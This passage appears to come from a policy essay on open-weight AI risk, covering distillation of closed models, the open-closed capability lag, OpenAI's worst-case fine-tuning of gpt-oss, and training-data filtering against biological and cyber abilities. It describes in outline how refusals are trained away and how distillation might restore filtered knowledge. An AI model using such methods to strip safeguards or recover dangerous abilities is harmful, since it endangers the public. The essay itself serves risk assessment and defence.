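| Cost | About $84,000 for 4 billion tokens and one round of fine-tuning at the earlier prices, plus any reinforcement learning | Nothing to download; tens of dollars an hour to run a very large model |
| Delay | Probably weeks for one skill, months for broad ability | Hours |
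| Who can do it | Developers with a strong base model, training skills and enough access to the API | Anyone can download; running the largest models takes several servers |
| Do safeguards survive? | The provider's filters limit what the student sees, but don't control the student afterwards | Refusals do until someone trains them away; the provider's filters and monitoring don't apply |
| Can it be undone? | The provider can stop further collection, but can't recall saved answers or trained students | No |

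The download estimates are based on Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A one-gigabit connection can download them in about three and a half hours. Holding them in memory takes at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which means three standard eight-chip servers. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, those servers cost $36 to $72 an hour. A home computer couldn't run the model, but a small company or a criminal group could afford the servers at that rate.

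Withholding weights does least to stop an ability from spreading when providers freely sell it, as they do with general programming, and does more when their models refuse to answer. In the experiment described earlier, training on a safeguarded model's permitted answers left about 60% of the chemistry gap. Someone with the weights could instead remove the refusals and ask the model directly.

The weakest part of the case for withholding is the claim that copying is stoppable, since providers can't see sales of saved conversations.

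### From a closed model to an open teacher

Copying through an API spreads an ability most when the copy's weights are then released openly. Once a well-funded developer distils a closed model into an open-weight one, nobody else needs fraudulent accounts or a research team to get what the student model learned. Only one developer has to do this. If ten developers copied a model and each independently had a 20% chance of publishing its student's weights, the chance that at least one would do so is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

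The published student can then be used as a teacher, and it is more convenient than the closed model. Its users see every reasoning trace and every token probability, and no provider can limit their queries or close their accounts. It can also be cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, uses about 104 billion parameters per token, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Generating 4 billion tokens with it takes about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs $1,000 to $4,700 at the chip prices and efficiency assumed earlier. The same number of tokens from a closed model cost $80,000 in the earlier example. The actual cost of using Kimi would be higher than this estimate, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

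Western developers already use Chinese open models this way. In July 2026 the US start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. The company pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began the next stage of training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (Axios, 2026) also reports this.

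This first round of fine-tuning took a small fraction of the compute. Most of the later training was reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts at tasks. Inkling slightly outscored K2.5 on one software engineering test, 77.6% to 76.8%, but that doesn't show how much of its ability came from K2.5. On a test of weapons and violence, it refused far more harmful requests than K2.5, scoring 78.0% to 54.1%. A student model's safety behaviour therefore depends heavily on what its own developer does.

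Copying didn't keep Inkling from coming to regulators' attention either, because its pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, just above the EU's compute threshold.

Thinking Machines appears to have done nothing improper. Willison explains that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, K2.5's predecessor, added one condition to the permissive MIT licence, which is that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

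*To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes a longer chain in which Chinese developers allegedly extract abilities from US models without permission and publish the resulting weights, and Western companies then lawfully train on those. Inkling is an example only if K2.5 learned from Claude, a claim that is part of the disputed case against Moonshot. The essay also cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Any ability that reaches Qwen therefore spreads widely.

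### How far behind are open models?

If the developer of the best closed model published its weights, everyone would immediately have capabilities that open models might otherwise reach later. Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

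For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time between the two dates, so it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

Epoch AI tested whether one model was significantly better than another by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. An open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous, since a model could come out behind in 94% of them and still count as caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

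Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, shows the difference between the stricter and the generous rule. It scored 151.6, but Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so under the stricter rule K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely, so under the generous rule K2.6 could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even with a later model.

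The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The true lag may be longer than either figure, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models. AISI separately estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

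Open models are about four months behind closed ones, which limits what a closed provider gains by blocking distillation. A developer who loses access to the closed model can distill from an open one instead. But if the lag is this short partly because developers of open models copied closed ones, blocking all of those developers would lengthen it.

### Testing for the worst case before release

OpenAI applied the idea of marginal risk before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

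*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of an open-weight model. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests.

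They then trained it to be as dangerous as possible. For biology, they gave it a web browser and collected expert data, including laboratory protocols with errors that OpenAI's o3 had inserted for the model to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competition problems.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged o3 below High in both fields, so it concluded that gpt-oss was too. The fine-tuned model was generally stronger in biology than the open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in the comparison. But on most tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk minimal.

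That conclusion is reasonable for August 2025, but it depends on the comparisons. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 may have understated it, because they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version or splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. If o3's safeguards worked well, attackers got less than that from the public version, and an open model of similar ability would add more.

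The tests also couldn't include stronger teacher models that came later, although an attacker in 2026 would do better to start from a newer open model than from gpt-oss.

A series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each one adds little. In Epoch AI's table, Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 in July 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December. Kimi K2.5 followed with 148.2 in January 2026, then GLM-5.1 with 149.9 and Kimi K2.6 with 151.6 in April. Each gain is under two points, less than the uncertainty in any one score, but together they come to almost six. Developers that ask only whether their model is much better than the last open one could approve every release. Comparing each model to a fixed baseline, as some company frameworks do, avoids this.

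### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the underlying knowledge. A developer could instead keep the knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They searched the data for terms that often appear in texts related to biological weapons. The strictest filter dropped every document with two or more such terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter ran a classifier on some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

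The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology relevant to weapons, but as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

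Fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens costs only about $15 to $70 by the earlier formula. O'Brien and colleagues therefore showed that their model resisted a cheap attack, though finding that much relevant text is harder than paying for the chips. The attack also restored little of the text the filter had removed. If the removed documents were of average length, they totaled about 42 billion tokens, 140 times as many as the attack used, though much of that text was probably harmless biology.

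Their models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for example through a search tool. No defence they tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with this kind of lookup.

OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biosecurity text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model that had the full datasets. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn most of a subject from half the material. Filtering probably has to remove nearly everything relevant before it makes much difference.

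### Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. Moonshot hasn't published the test and nobody has independently verified the scores, according to The Indian Express. Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

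Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and by that standard it may have succeeded. IT之家 lists a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If that version's weights are also public, filtering kept the released Kimi from setting a new record for open models.

K3.1 Pro is still capable of cyberattacks. IT之家 reports that it scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, a browser test. In the British and American assessment in July, K3 scored 32.2% on the same test and the leading US models scored 76.2%. The two Kimi scores come from different testers who may have used different settings, so some of the increase may not be real. If most of it is real, the model improved greatly at exploits while its developer was trying to limit that skill. General programming skill would explain this, and it would also make a gap in K3's training data a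 less likely reason for K3's weak results in July.

IT之家 reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. Filtering the new training data can't remove what K3 had already learned, and K3's own weights remain available.

### Could distillation restore what filtering removed?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test. It would take a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, train the filtered model on a stronger teacher's answers, and measure

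share restored = (filtered model after − filtered model before) / (unfiltered model − filtered model before)

Developers could probably close much of the 9.5-point gap on Moonshot's test, because teacher models with safeguards answer programming questions freely and reinforcement learning can provide practice at finding flaws.

Specialised biological knowledge should be harder to restore. Distillation transfers facts less well than reasoning, and a safeguarded teacher's answers leave out the most dangerous facts. The unlearning experiments of Lee and colleagues, described earlier, support this, since students that had never learned a subject were slow to acquire it. An open-weight teacher with its refusals removed could supply the missing facts. But an attacker with such a teacher could ask it the questions directly, and would benefit from restoring the filtered model only if that model were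 better at the rest of the task. Even then, the attacker could paste the teacher's answers into the filtered model's prompt instead of training it.

Filtering can therefore keep one release from adding much risk, but it does little about knowledge that other open models already have. It would protect more if every developer of leading open models did it, but a copier could still start from an older, unfiltered base model.

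### What governments and developers could do

One proposal is to use sanctions or bans on use to restrict open models whose developers relied on unauthorised distillation. This could deter companies that want foreign customers and deny them some of the profit from copying. But regulators would have to prove the copying, the restriction would mainly affect firms that obey it, and published weights would stay in circulation. Tom's Hardware reports that China has also promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses accusations of copying to contain its AI industry.

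The Chinese government may itself restrict some releases. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and limiting exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that officials have also discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models. Companies that had already downloaded the weights could keep using them but would not get newer versions.

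Sequoia Capital would rather give Western developers a legal way to learn from US models. Leading companies would sell verified customers the right to train on their models' outputs, with limits on volume, audits, and restrictions on the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities. They could also delay access to their newest models. As a venture capital firm, Sequoia stands to gain from cheaper access for start-ups, but the proposal would also make start-ups less dependent on training with Chinese models. It wouldn't contain abilities, because customers could publish the models they trained. Its effect on risk would depend on how long access was delayed and whether the restrictions held.

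Developers can also decide case by case whether to release weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and as Axios suggests Thinking Machines may do with later models. Outside testers could help if the developer offers a model through an API before publishing its weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 before its weights were due on 27 July, but no rule required Moonshot to wait for the result or act on it.

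Semafor argued in a July column that enforcing a ban on open models would be futile and that governments should prepare for powerful models without safeguards. It added that Chinese open models didn't yet seem capable of much damage. The scores reported for K3.1 Pro three months later suggest that this is no longer true, which strengthens the case for preparing. The Decoder quotes AISI as warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

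Preparing for cyberattacks mostly means fixing flaws before open models can exploit them. A lag of four to seven months is enough to patch a browser that updates itself, but many hospitals and factories take longer to replace old software. Biological defences such as vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment can take years to build, so withholding weights and filtering training data matter more for biological threats.
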